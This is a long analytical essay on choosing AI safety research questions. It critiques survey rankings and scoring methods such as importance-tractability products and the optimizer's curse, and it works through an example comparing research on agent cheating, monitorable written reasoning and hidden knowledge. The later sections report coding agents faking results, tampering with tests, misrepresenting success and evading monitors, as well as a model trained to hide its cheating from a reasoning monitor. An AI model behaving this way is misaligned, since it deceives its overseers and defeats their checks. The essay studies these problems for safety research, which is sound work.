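The exact order means very little. The top area would have come third if one of the three people who rated its importance had chosen 4 instead of 5. Even the area with the most raters, finding hidden abilities, has a margin of error from about third place to fifteenth.

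The broad pattern is more believable. Six of the top ten areas involve testing for dangerous abilities, while theories of why deep learning works are near the bottom. Respondents rated areas they knew, which might have led them to favour their own work, and 52 of the 53 did find at least one area both important and tractable. But the three people who rated the study of optimisation, a branch of deep learning theory, gave it an average importance of only 2.

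The twelve raters disagreed more about building AI systems that researchers can verify are safe than about any other area. Its average scores of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability seem mildly favorable, but they hide a split between two camps. A funder would learn more by asking each camp for its reasons than by using the averages.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked only 76 of the areas, because the other 29 had two or fewer ratings on at least one question. The unranked areas include everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of how well AI can do AI research. A reader who sees only the ranking could easily mistake their absence for a low score.

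The list of the fifteen most promising areas also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues set a minimum average of 4 on both questions, but the published list is just the top fifteen by promise, and two of those areas fall short on tractability. Applying the rule replaces them with pluralistic value alignment, which tries to serve people with different values, and research on transparency and communication between agents.

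### What $10 million would buy

The survey's question about tractability already includes neglectedness because it concerns absolute tractability, meaning what a fixed amount of extra resources would achieve. Suppose funders have spent $10 million on one area and $100 million on another, and the same percentage increase in funding would bring equal progress in both. Another $10 million would double the funding of the first but add only 10% to the second. Under logarithmic returns, it would bring about seven times as much progress in the first. An analyst who then multiplied by neglectedness would count neglectedness twice and make the first area look more than seventy times as good.

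O'Brien and colleagues were therefore right to multiply only two factors. It is less clear whether respondents allowed for existing work, because the survey didn't include how much funders already spend on each area. For example, companies and government institutes were already testing models for dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that this testing needs more money, noting that five of the 31 respondents who favoured it named a lack of funding for talented people as the main obstacle. Those answers are evidence of a shortage, but they don't show that it is larger than the shortage in other areas.

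The choice of a $10 million budget also affects which areas look intractable. The summary lists eight areas that are important but hard to advance on that budget, and the full table lists nine.

| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the hardware and software supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
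| Stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 |

Understanding how models reason also ranks twelfth on the list of most promising areas, so the same pair of scores put it in both groups.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the hard areas need larger programmes lasting several years. This is plausible for security, where a partial defence may not stop any attackers. But respondents considered only a sum of $10 million, so their answers can't show which areas would make progress with $100 million. Asking about both amounts would have helped.

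Even $10 million is too large a unit for many funders. In a call for proposals that closed in April 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, an average of less than $2 million each. At the survey's scale of $10 million each, that money would cover four areas.

### Where the rankings overlap

Few areas appear in all three rankings, and the boundaries never match exactly. The table compares only the scores for helpfulness or importance.

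| Area | 2020 (out of 10) | 2022 (out of 3) | 2025 (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 3 | 3.38 to 4.38 |
| Robustness | 1 (new conditions) | 3 (adversarial) | 3.25 (adversarial) |
| Several agents | 2 (training) | 3 (cooperation) | 4.57 (security) |
| Agent foundations | 3 | Not rated | 3.55 (embedded agency) |
| Accountability | 8 | Not rated | Too few ratings |

Interpretability does well in every ranking, though the 2025 respondents preferred checking and applying its methods over analysing a model's internal features and circuits. Critch rated its neglect 6/10 in 2020, while Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it the lowest neglectedness rating in 2022. These ratings seem to conflict, but they probably describe the same situation, in which interpretability had plenty of researchers and money but had made little progress. Critch counts a lack of progress as neglect, whereas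 Hendrycks and Mazeika base neglectedness on how crowded the field is and count the lack of progress under tractability.

The rankings differ in substance on robustness. Critch's examples of research on new conditions include a 2016 paper, co-written by Hendrycks, on detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this problem anomaly detection and give it three dots for importance. They see little risk of side effects because most of the research looks for better warning signs without changing the model. That answers the worry that safety work makes models more capable, but Critch's worry was that it makes them easier to sell. A good anomaly detector could make a model easier to sell without raising its score on any capabilities benchmark.

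Multi-agent research scored high in 2025 partly because the survey asked about securing and testing groups of agents, whereas Critch had assessed the training of interacting agents. Critch expected that training to help companies deploy fleets of machines. Critch saw the most promise in getting agents with competing goals to cooperate, but warned that even this might help machines collude against people. Critch might well have scored the work in the survey higher.

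### A list without scores

Organisations also publish research priorities without rating them. O'Brien and colleagues note that broad overviews of the field, including the Singapore Consensus, don't rank its research directions. Anthropic's Alignment Science team took a similar approach, asking its members to describe open problems they considered important. The team's test was whether AI developers would find research done today useful for making their future systems safe.

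The list contains no numerical scores, but some of its comments amount to rough ones. The team calls research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning important but underexplored. It says it knows of no attempts to detect automatically when a strong model understands something that a weaker one doesn't. By contrast, it describes research on models' internal workings as extensive, though it sees room for new approaches.

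Anthropic also says that it would like to see progress in many of these directions but lacks the capacity to invest in them. This is useful evidence for an outside researcher about both the counterfactual discount and the chance of adoption, because at least one company doesn't plan to do the work soon and expects to want the results. Choosing problems this way would miss research that developers would rather not use, such as ways of holding them to account, which Critch ranked highest.

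## What goes wrong when scores are multiplied

The formula for marginal value multiplies quantities, such as the share of a problem solved or the number of people working on it. Published rankings mostly contain ratings, which only put problems in order. A headcount of 100 is twice a headcount of 50, but an expert who rates one problem 4 and another 2 has said only that the first matters more, not that it matters twice as much.

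Multiplying ratings can therefore put problems in the wrong order. Multiplying quantities can also go wrong, for instance when the factors depend on one another or when someone picks the top item from a long list of rough estimates.

### Ratings that look like quantities

O'Brien and colleagues ranked areas by multiplying the average ratings from their 2025 survey. These are two of their areas.

| | Importance | Tractability | Product |
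|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| Methods and metrics for evaluating models | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.4 |

Multiplying the scores puts evaluation methods ahead by a third. But suppose each extra point of importance means ten times as much harm prevented, and each extra point of tractability means twice as much progress. Access control is then about four times as important, while evaluation methods are 2.7 times as tractable, so access control leads by a factor of about 1.5.

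The survey had no question about how much a point on each scale was worth. Access control ranked 44th of the 76 areas, but it could rank anywhere from 4th to 71st depending on those values.

Even the numbers assigned to the answers affect the ranking. If the five answers were numbered 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, access control would drop to 48th. If they were numbered −2 to 2, the area that came last in the survey would overtake access control, because multiplying its two negative ratings gives a positive number.

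Safety engineers have long had the same trouble with risk matrices, tables that turn a hazard's ratings for frequency and severity into a priority level. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give two very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller risk a higher rating. Two people can also rate the same risk in opposite ways.

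Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. The same can happen with importance and tractability. Suppose an analyst measures both from 0 to 1, calls anything above 0.5 high, and ranks problems by how many high scores they have. A problem with 0.40 for importance and 0.35 for tractability has no high scores and a product of 0.14. One with 0.70 and 0.05 has one high score and a product of 0.035, so the analyst prefers a problem that is only a quarter as good. If the two factors always add up to 0.75, as they do here, any problem with one high score has a lower product than any problem with none, so the analyst gets every such comparison wrong.

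The survey doesn't have this pattern. Its average ratings for importance and tractability have a positive correlation of about 0.5. However, experts who like an area may rate it highly on both questions, and multiplying the ratings would then count their enthusiasm twice.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes failure mode and effects analysis, a method that resembles the ITN product more closely. Engineers rank the severity of a failure from 1 to 10 and multiply that rank by other ratings. The severity scale runs from annoyances, through the loss of secondary and primary functions, to failures of safety. Multiplying treats a failure ranked 10 as ten times as bad as one ranked 1, although a fatal accident is far more than ten times as bad as an annoyance.

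The best remedy is to tell raters what each point stands for before they answer, as 80,000 Hours does with its rubrics. Someone using existing ratings can try several conversions and trust only the comparisons that hold under all of them. For example, the survey's top area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, scored at least as high on both questions as every other area except testing whether models help with weapons, so no conversion can push it below second place.

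### Factors that depend on one another

Suppose someone chooses one of two puzzles by tossing a coin and seals it in a box. The hard puzzle pays $1,000, but a player has only a 0.1% chance of solving it in an hour. The easy one pays $1, and the player has a 99% chance of solving it in that time. The average reward is $500.50 and the average chance of success is just under 50%, so multiplying the averages gives about $248.

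The player can actually expect less than $1, with 50 cents coming from the hard puzzle and 49.5 cents from the easy one. Multiplying the averages overstates the value of an hour's work by a factor of about 250, because the large reward comes only with the puzzle the player will almost certainly fail to solve.

Alignment problems can have the same structure. If alignment is hard, failures are likely and a solution matters a lot, but each doubling of effort achieves little. If alignment is easy, each doubling achieves more, but a solution matters less. The two cases below are equally likely, and their averages match the figures for problem A.

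| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (risk removed by a full solution) | 3.8 points | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| Tractability (share solved by a doubling) | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Risk removed by a doubling | 0.076 points | 0.036 points | 0.056 points |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.2 points, which is 3.6 times the true figure. If problem B's score is not similarly inflated, correcting A's score reduces its advantage over B from a factor of 8 to 2.2.

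Multiplying the averages can also give too low a figure. A serious danger might show up clearly in experiments, which would make the problem more tractable in the case where it matters most. Swapping the two tractability figures raises the risk removed by a doubling to 0.344 points, 1.7 times the product of the averages. Neglectedness can also depend on importance, since a danger that turns out to be serious will probably attract more researchers.

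With I for importance and T for tractability, the general rule is

average of I × T = (average of I × average of T) + covariance of I and T

The covariance is positive when the factors rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. Its size can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. If each factor has a standard deviation of 30% of its average, the covariance therefore corrects the product of the averages by at most 9%. In the table, the standard deviations are 90% and 80% of the averages, and the correction reaches its maximum of 72%. An analyst needs to worry about the correction only when both factors are very uncertain.

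When the factors are correlated, it is safer to describe two or three possible futures and to estimate and multiply all the factors within each. The final score is the average of those products, weighted by how likely each future is.

### Adding logarithmic scores

Adding logarithmic scores, as 80,000 Hours does, is equivalent to multiplying only if the analyst averages over uncertain outcomes before taking logarithms. Suppose solving a problem has a 10% chance of being worth a billion units of good and a 90% chance of being worth a million. Its average value is about 101 million, which scores 16 on a scale where one unit scores 0 and each factor of ten adds two points. If the analyst instead scores the two outcomes separately, they get 18 and 12, and the weighted average is 12.6. That is 3.4 points too low, which undervalues the problem by a factor of 50.

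This mistake penalises long shots, and many alignment problems are long shots. It matters much less for ordinary uncertainty. For example, if every score from 3 to 5 is equally likely, the correct score is about 4.2 rather than 4.

People may also treat zero as the lowest possible score, although the logarithm of a small enough number is negative. On an 80,000 Hours scale for neglectedness, a problem that received $100 billion a year scored 0. Health in poor countries received about $300 billion and should have scored about −1, but its published score was 2. Some of the difference may be justified, since not all of that money is well spent. Taken at face value, the published score makes the problem look 30 times as neglected as it is. The same mistake could inflate the score of a very narrow alignment question, because its importance may fall below the lowest row of a rubric.

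A harmful outcome has a negative value, so it has no logarithm. The earlier project, which was equally likely to remove 6 percentage points of extinction risk or add 4, removes 1 point on average, and an analyst can convert that average to a score. But someone who scores the outcomes separately can't score the bad one, and leaving it out makes the project look six times as good, as if it removed 6 points instead of 1.

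The remedy for all three mistakes is to average the possible outcomes, including the harmful ones, before taking any logarithm. Organisations that publish scores probably do this most of the time, but someone working alone to score a list of research questions could easily forget.

### Widening the problem

An analyst can make a problem look better by adding parts that nobody can solve. Suppose a campaign aims to vaccinate 100 people, and doubling its effort would reach 10 of them, so its tractability is 10%. Someone then redefines the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone, whom the campaign cannot reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, and neglectedness hardly changes because almost nobody works in the war zone.

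Doubling the effort still vaccinates only 10 people, so tractability should fall to 0.01%. But an analyst who believes that tractability never varies by more than a factor of a hundred will put it at 0.1%. That estimate implies that doubling the effort would vaccinate 100 people instead of 10, even though the campaign would spend the money in the same way.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* exempts problems with no plan of attack from its rule, so it doesn't support using the rule this way. But the ranges of the scales make this error easy. According to the article, 80,000 Hours lets scale vary by eight orders of magnitude and neglectedness by six. If tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, redefining a problem in a way that raises its importance more than a hundredfold will raise its total score, as long as neglectedness stays the same.

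This can happen unintentionally. "Detecting hidden aims" is fairly specific, but "making sure that advanced AI goes well" could include how people divide up the resources of other planets. Few people today have any idea how to influence that, yet it could account for most of the estimated importance.

The analyst should fix the problem's boundaries before scoring, by writing down what the next researcher would work on and using that description for all three factors. This also prevents the mismatch caused by counting effort on only part of a problem. The analyst can then check the scores by scoring the same work under a wider and a narrower name. The researcher would do the same good either way, so if the product changes, one of the factors is wrong.

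### The top of a noisy list

Even with fixed boundaries and independent factors, anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, because an estimate that is too high is more likely to come top than one that is too low.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation of how far the highest estimate exceeds its option's true value when all the options are equally good. The average excess is about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, and about two with 30. If one standard deviation is a factor of three on a logarithmic scale, the highest-scoring of 30 equally good alignment problems will typically look about nine times as good as it is.

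The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, with both the gaps between those values and the disappointment measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
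| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had put the disappointment at a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.

The curse also favours options that analysts know little about, since larger errors produce more extreme estimates. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is correctly labelled 50. Each of the other nine holds 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die and range from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50.

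The usual remedy, as with tractability scores, is to move each estimate towards the average for its group:

adjusted value = average + s × (estimate − average)

Here s is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. The nine uncertain labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. That makes s about 0.07. The adjusted value of the box marked 60 is then 49.4, so someone who had seen only the labels would have been right to choose the box marked 50.

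This is a simple version of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole list to help correct each item. Smith and Winkler's paper used this approach, as did a similar one a year later, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who co-wrote the later paper.

The same correction also applies to the survey's importance ratings, which average 3.82 across all 76 areas. If individual answers about an area have a standard deviation of one point, an average from three raters is much less reliable than one from sixteen.

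| Area | Raters | Average importance | Adjusted importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge | 3 | 5.00 | 4.33 |
| Testing for deception and scheming | 4 | 4.75 | 4.29 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.41 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.26 |

Overseeing agents now comes first, mainly because more people rated it. If the variance of the raters' answers were half as large, forecasting would stay ahead. Like any average of ratings, the correction assumes that the points on the scale are evenly spaced.

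Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjusted values still depend on someone's judgement about the errors and the spread of true values. Those judgements are especially hard to make about alignment research, where people rarely learn what a project was worth. One commenter pointed out that the correction usually leaves the top choice unchanged. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and belong to the same group, they shrink by the same proportion and stay in the same order, so the analyst would still choose the same problem but expect less from it.

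Splitting money among the top three problems doesn't remove the curse, because the second and third are probably overrated too. Analysts can also overcorrect. GiveWell already multiplies its estimate for treating intestinal worms by 0.13, because the evidence for higher incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. A full correction for the curse on top of that would count some of the same doubt twice.

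The simplest protection for a short list is to have new people score the top few problems without seeing the first scores. They are unlikely to make all the same errors, so a problem that ranked first by luck will usually score lower the second time.

### Testing the ranking

Before relying on a ranking, an analyst should give each factor a range and see how often the order changes. Suppose each of the six numbers used to compare A and B has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of its true value, and the errors are independent. Then B has about a 10% chance of being the better choice, despite A's eightfold lead. If the 90% range is a factor of ten instead, that chance rises to 27%.

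Changing one number at a time can miss the most important cases, because a single belief often affects several numbers. Someone who expects powerful AI within two years may think that hidden aims are more dangerous, that fewer researchers will have worked on them by the deadline, and that less of the work will finish in time. The analyst should change all three numbers at once. If A stays ahead whether one expects fast or slow progress, the choice doesn't depend on which expectation is right.

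A single overall judgement can contain all the same errors as a product of scores, and nobody else can see where they are. The top item on a list ranked by gut feeling is also likely to be overrated, perhaps by more than the top item on a list ranked by multiplied scores.

Separate factors make disagreements easier to resolve. Suppose two researchers' estimates of the value of working on A differ by a factor of 40. If one counted 10 people working on it and the other counted 200, the headcount accounts for a factor of 20. An hour's search may settle that, leaving only a factor of two to argue about. Independent errors also partly cancel. When each of three factors is probably within a factor of three of the truth, their product is probably within a factor of seven, rather than the 27 that would result if all three were off by a factor of three in the same direction.

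This advantage disappears if the analyst already has a favourite and adjusts the factors until it wins. One safeguard is to estimate one factor for every problem before starting on the next factor, and to calculate the products only at the end. Another is to make a second estimate by a different method, such as asking what a particular research group could achieve in three years. If the two results differ tenfold, at least one contains a large mistake, and looking for it is better than averaging the two results.

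## Using the framework to choose between research questions

Suppose a researcher expects the first dangerous model in three years and is choosing between three questions. Before estimating anything, the researcher writes down what each one covers:

- **Cheating:** how to stop coding agents from faking results, tampering with tests or otherwise passing a task without doing it. Attacks on systems outside the task don't count.
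- **Written reasoning:** how to train a model without making its written reasoning less useful for predicting what it will do. Building the monitors that read the reasoning doesn't count.
- **Hidden knowledge:** how to get a model to report what it internally treats as true when its supervisors can't check the answer. Catching lies that people can check doesn't count.

### The evidence on each question

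Cheating is easy to provoke. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and the seven agents tested cheated at rates from 20.8% to 76.1%. A prompt about the validity of results lowered the rate by only 6 percentage points. Severe cases are much rarer in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%.

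The importance of this question depends largely on whether models that learn to cheat also become dangerous in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated an Anthropic experiment on open models and found that they sometimes did, but not consistently across tests.

Researchers are also moving into the area quickly. In May 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) still described benchmarks for cheating as scarce. By September, there were at least three more: BAITBENCH; *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which plants detectable opportunities to cheat in 89 coding environments; and *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which extends to mathematical research and office work.

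A promising method already exists for written reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) sampled several chains of reasoning for each prompt, each followed by an output. They rewarded a chain if its output was more likely after that chain than after the others. For example, if an output had a 60% chance after its own chain and a 20% chance on average across the group, the reward would be ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, before dividing by the length of the output. They also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain, so that it couldn't easily turn its words into a private code. They trained the model without using a monitor, so it had no particular monitor to learn to fool.

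Researchers tried this extra training on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of its cheats before the training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The share of cases in which the model cheated also fell, from 86.3% to 26.6%.

This was a small model that the researchers had trained to evade a monitor, so the method may work less well on commercial models. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

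There is no comparable method for eliciting a model's hidden knowledge. If supervisors reward answers they can't check, they may only teach the model to say what the supervisors would believe. O'Brien and colleagues list this among the questions that probably need larger programmes lasting several years.

### The calculation

The headcounts for the second and third questions come from the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025*, whose reviewers say they aren't specialists in almost any of the areas they cover. They estimated that 10 to 100 people worked on monitoring written reasoning, 20 to 40 on extracting hidden knowledge, and 20 to 70 on the agenda closest to cheating. The cheating estimate is probably out of date after a year of new benchmarks, so the table uses a guess of 150. The monitoring estimate includes people who build monitors, so it may be too high for the narrower question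 here.

These counts include safety researchers at companies. So that no work is counted twice, the chance of a solution without the newcomer covers only work outside these counts, such as work by product teams and AI agents.

| | Cheating | Written reasoning | Hidden knowledge | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (points of extinction risk) | 1 (0.3–3) | 1 (0.3–3) | 2 (0.5–8) | Illustrative |
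| People at work | 150 (50–450) | 30 (10–100) | 30 (20–40) | Last two ranges sourced, the rest illustrative |
| Chance that uncounted work solves it | 80% (60–90%) | 50% (20–70%) | 20% (5–40%) | Illustrative |
| Share solved by a doubling | 20% (10–40%) | 10% (5–20%) | 2% (0.5–8%) | Illustrative |
| Value of one more researcher (thousandths of a point) | 0.27 | 1.67 | 1.07 | Calculated |

The last row is importance times the share solved by a doubling, divided by the number of people, times the chance that the uncounted work fails. For written reasoning, that is 1 × 0.10 ÷ 30 × 0.50.

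The 80% for cheating reflects how far OpenAI and Anthropic have already reduced it. Companies have more mixed incentives for written reasoning. They use it to monitor their models, but shortening it saves money and can remove information that a monitor needs. The 2% for hidden knowledge multiplies a one-in-five chance that a general method is within reach by the 10% progress per doubling expected if it is.

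### What overturns the ranking

Written reasoning comes first, but its lead over hidden knowledge is only a factor of 1.6. Any of these changes would reverse the order:

- More than 47 people already work on written reasoning.
- The chance that uncounted work keeps written reasoning informative is above 68%.
- The chance that a general method for hidden knowledge is within reach is above 31%.
- Solving hidden knowledge would remove more than 3.1 points of risk.

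The first is well within the published range of 10 to 100 people. If each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, hidden knowledge has about a 40% chance of being the better choice.

Research on cheating is one-sixth as valuable as research on written reasoning. Changing any one estimate within its range would not close the gap, but changing two could. If 50 people were working on cheating instead of 150, and its importance were 3 points instead of 1, it would come first. Under the same assumptions about the ranges, cheating has about a one-in-eight chance of being the better choice.

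Changing a question's boundary can have a larger effect than changing any estimate. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, while Gray Swan found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in only 0.8% of runs. Suppose the researcher widens the cheating question to include unsanctioned attacks, raises its importance to 3 points, and lowers the chance that others solve it to 50%. If headcount and progress per doubling stay the same, its value rises to 2.0 and it ranks first. But the wider question also has more people working on it and is harder to solve. With 300 people and 10% progress per doubling, its value is 0.5 and it ranks last again.

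A single belief can also change several numbers at once. Someone who expects AI agents to solve most problems that have a reliable score before dangerous models arrive might raise the chance that a problem is solved without the newcomer to 95% for cheating, 80% for written reasoning and 25% for hidden knowledge. Hidden knowledge then leads written reasoning by a factor of 1.5. Someone who expects the danger within a year might think there is too little time for the agents to help or anyone to develop a new method. They might lower the chance that written reasoning is solved without the newcomer to 30%, and progress on hidden knowledge to 0.5% per doubling. Written reasoning then leads by a factor of nearly nine. Both people expect fast progress in AI, but they disagree about whether useful research agents or dangerous models will come first.

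### What the product leaves out for one person

The table gives the value of an average newcomer. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* multiplies the average impact of a job by personal fit, which is how well someone expects to perform compared with the typical person in the field. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Personal fit* instead compares that person with the other candidates likely to take the job. The second definition matters more when a research group has a fixed number of places, because someone else would fill the place if that person didn't.

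Fit can depend on a researcher's colleagues as well as their skill. 80,000 Hours cites a study of star investment analysts who tended to fall in the industry rankings after changing firms, which suggests that their success had depended partly on their colleagues. A researcher with a strong record in one group should be cautious about expecting the same results when working alone.

Access to models and data also differs between the questions. Anwar and colleagues could run part of their work on GPT-OSS-120B, a large model with public weights, but anyone repeating it needs enough computing power to train a model of that size. Someone studying cheating can build artificial tests with few resources, but may need records of real sessions to learn whether the results apply to ordinary use. If lacking those records halves a researcher's chance of producing a useful result, it also halves the value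 of choosing that question.

Starting with a lower-ranked question can even be justified by what the researcher learns from it. Suppose a year spent training agents not to cheat makes the researcher 50% more productive on written reasoning for the next two years. The three years are worth 1.76 thousandths of a point, compared with 1.67 for spending all three on written reasoning. Starting with agents is better only if the researcher couldn't learn the same skills just as quickly while working on written reasoning.

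Coordination can also matter, because the problem on which a researcher would individually do the most good may not be the best assignment for the group. A group might have one place on written reasoning and one on hidden knowledge. One researcher is three times as productive as average on written reasoning and four times as productive on hidden knowledge, while a second is average on written reasoning and half as productive as average on hidden knowledge. Individually, the first would do more good on written reasoning (a value of 5.0) than on hidden knowledge (4.3). But the group's total value is higher if the first takes hidden knowledge and the second takes written reasoning (5.9) than if they swap places (5.5).

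### How much fit varies

A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* thought it would be surprising if personal fit differed by a factor of 100, for much the same reasons that tractability doesn't. Importance can easily differ by more than that. The article contrasts Ord's rough estimate of a 0.1% existential risk from nuclear war over the next century with the 30% or so that many alignment researchers gave for AI, which is about 300 times higher. On this view, people who choose problems mainly by fit give the most weight to one of the factors that vary least.

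The main evidence against this view is that people's output is so unequal. 80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders in many fields, which found that the top tenth made about half of the contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. Someone in the top tenth therefore contributed about 17 times as much, on average, as someone in the bottom half. The study also found that the most productive contributed about 100 times as much as the least productive.

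But those figures compare different people in the same field. As the commenter pointed out, someone choosing a question needs to know how their own advantage differs between the options. A good engineer would probably do well on both the question about cheating and the one about written reasoning. Some of the differences in output also come from luck, such as picking a question that turns out to be easy.

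Fit is also hard to predict. In the research that 80,000 Hours summarises, structured interviews had a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, unstructured interviews 0.19, and years of experience 0.07. Shrinking a predicted 17-fold advantage in the same way as a tractability score reduces it to about 3.3-fold at a correlation of 0.42, and 1.7-fold at 0.19. Either advantage is large enough to move hidden knowledge ahead of written reasoning, but neither is large enough to put cheating first.

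80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* says that fit is often the most important factor once someone has identified some promising paths. This is compatible with the commenter's argument, because importance varies enormously across all possible problems but much less among the few left after a first selection. In the table, importance varies by only a factor of two.

When two options are close, trying the work is better than thinking more about fit. 80,000 Hours recommends starting with a few hours of reading and conversations, then doing a project of one to four weeks, before committing to anything longer. Suppose a researcher is equally likely to be three times as productive as average on hidden knowledge or a third as productive, and is average on written reasoning. Choosing hidden knowledge without a test is worth 1.8 on average. If a one-month trial could reveal which case is true, the researcher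 could switch to written reasoning after a bad result, which would raise the average to 2.4. A month is less than 3% of the three years, so the trial would be well worth doing.

### Estimating one project directly

A researcher with a specific project in mind can skip the three factors and ask what the project would produce, who would use it, and what would change as a result. Suppose three people plan to spend a year adapting Anwar and colleagues' method to a large model trained on ordinary tasks, then publish the code and a set of tests. The numbers below are illustrative.

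| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The method works on a large model | 30% |
| A major developer adopts it because of this project | 10% |
| Share of the danger that comes from that developer | 25% |
| Share of the written-reasoning problem that the method solves there | 33% |
| Risk removed by a full solution everywhere | 1 point |

The product is 2.5 thousandths of a point. The project takes three researcher-years, the same as one newcomer staying for three years, so we can compare it with the 1.67 in the earlier table. The two results are close, but both rely on the same guess of 1 point for importance, so their agreement doesn't show that this guess is right.

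The direct estimate is more useful for deciding what to check. The 10% chance of adoption is one of the least certain steps, and the team could ask engineers at two or three developers whether they would use the method and at what cost. If their answers lower the figure to 1%, the project's value falls tenfold. The factors in the earlier table would not show this, because the low chance of adoption was included in a single number for importance.

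Projects on the same question can also differ in how many people would use their results. Another benchmark for cheating would compete for users with several released in the past few months, whereas a training method that reduces cheating without teaching models to hide it might still find plenty of users. The table gives both projects the same value. For hidden knowledge, a researcher may struggle to say what three years of work would produce. The question could still be worth studying, but the 1.07 rests on a general belief about research rather than on a plan.

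### Screening and the final choice

Founders Pledge argued that high-stakes decisions should rest on detailed analysis of marginal value, and that the effective altruism movement had relied too heavily on the three factors. Donors can often do this analysis without measuring the size of the whole problem or the money already spent on it. One of its examples is an asteroid defence system that would cost $20 billion and save lives for about $2.50 each. If that estimate is right, a donor can compare the system with other ways of saving lives without knowing how much the world already spends on asteroid defence. A direct estimate of marginal value also doesn't have to assume diminishing returns.

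Direct estimates can also hide doubtful judgements. In another example, employing all the world's economists for 50 years might cost $300 billion. If this raised the chance of China's economic reforms, worth $14 trillion, by 4 percentage points, it would return about $1.87 per dollar, compared with $1.72 for a well-tested anti-poverty programme. But a commenter doubted that the economists deserved the credit, since leaders in poor countries could see which economies had become rich. The result depends on the 4-point figure, which is no easier to estimate than the share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve.

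A more moderate criticism is that the framework works only for comparing narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind that people can picture solving, such as malaria and diabetes. For problems less like these, people can easily put numbers on opinions they already hold without adding any evidence. By this standard, comparing cheating with written reasoning is fairly reliable, because both concern the effects of training and researchers can measure progress on both. Comparing either with hidden knowledge is less reliable, because nobody can yet describe what a solution to that problem would look like, and this makes the closest result in the table one of the least reliable.

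Even narrow questions can produce absurd scores. A researcher could ask how to keep written reasoning informative in Portuguese, find that nobody works on this, and give the question an infinite score for neglectedness, though the work might be no more valuable than the same work in English. Defenders of the framework reply that most useful measures fail in extreme cases, and that importance and neglectedness still help someone compare two problems when they know little else about them.

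The strongest defence of the framework is that using it as a quick screen saves time. If a direct estimate takes a week, making one for each of 200 questions would take almost four years. Screening each question for an hour, then spending a week on each of the best 20, would take about six months.

The screen will sometimes reject a good question. With the ranges in the earlier table, one question would have to lead another by a factor of about 14 for the researcher to be 95% sure that it was better. The cheating question trails by a factor of only six, so it shouldn't be ruled out if there are just three options. If there are 200, rejecting it is reasonable, because there isn't time to study every question that might turn out to be best. A project could skip the screen if it already has a concrete plan and a likely user.

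How much analysis to do after the screen depends on how serious a mistake would be. A researcher choosing a six-month project can make a rough direct estimate, try the work for a few weeks, and change course if it goes badly. A funder about to commit $40 million to a five-year programme can't change course so easily, and should first pay for several detailed estimates by people who disagree with one another.
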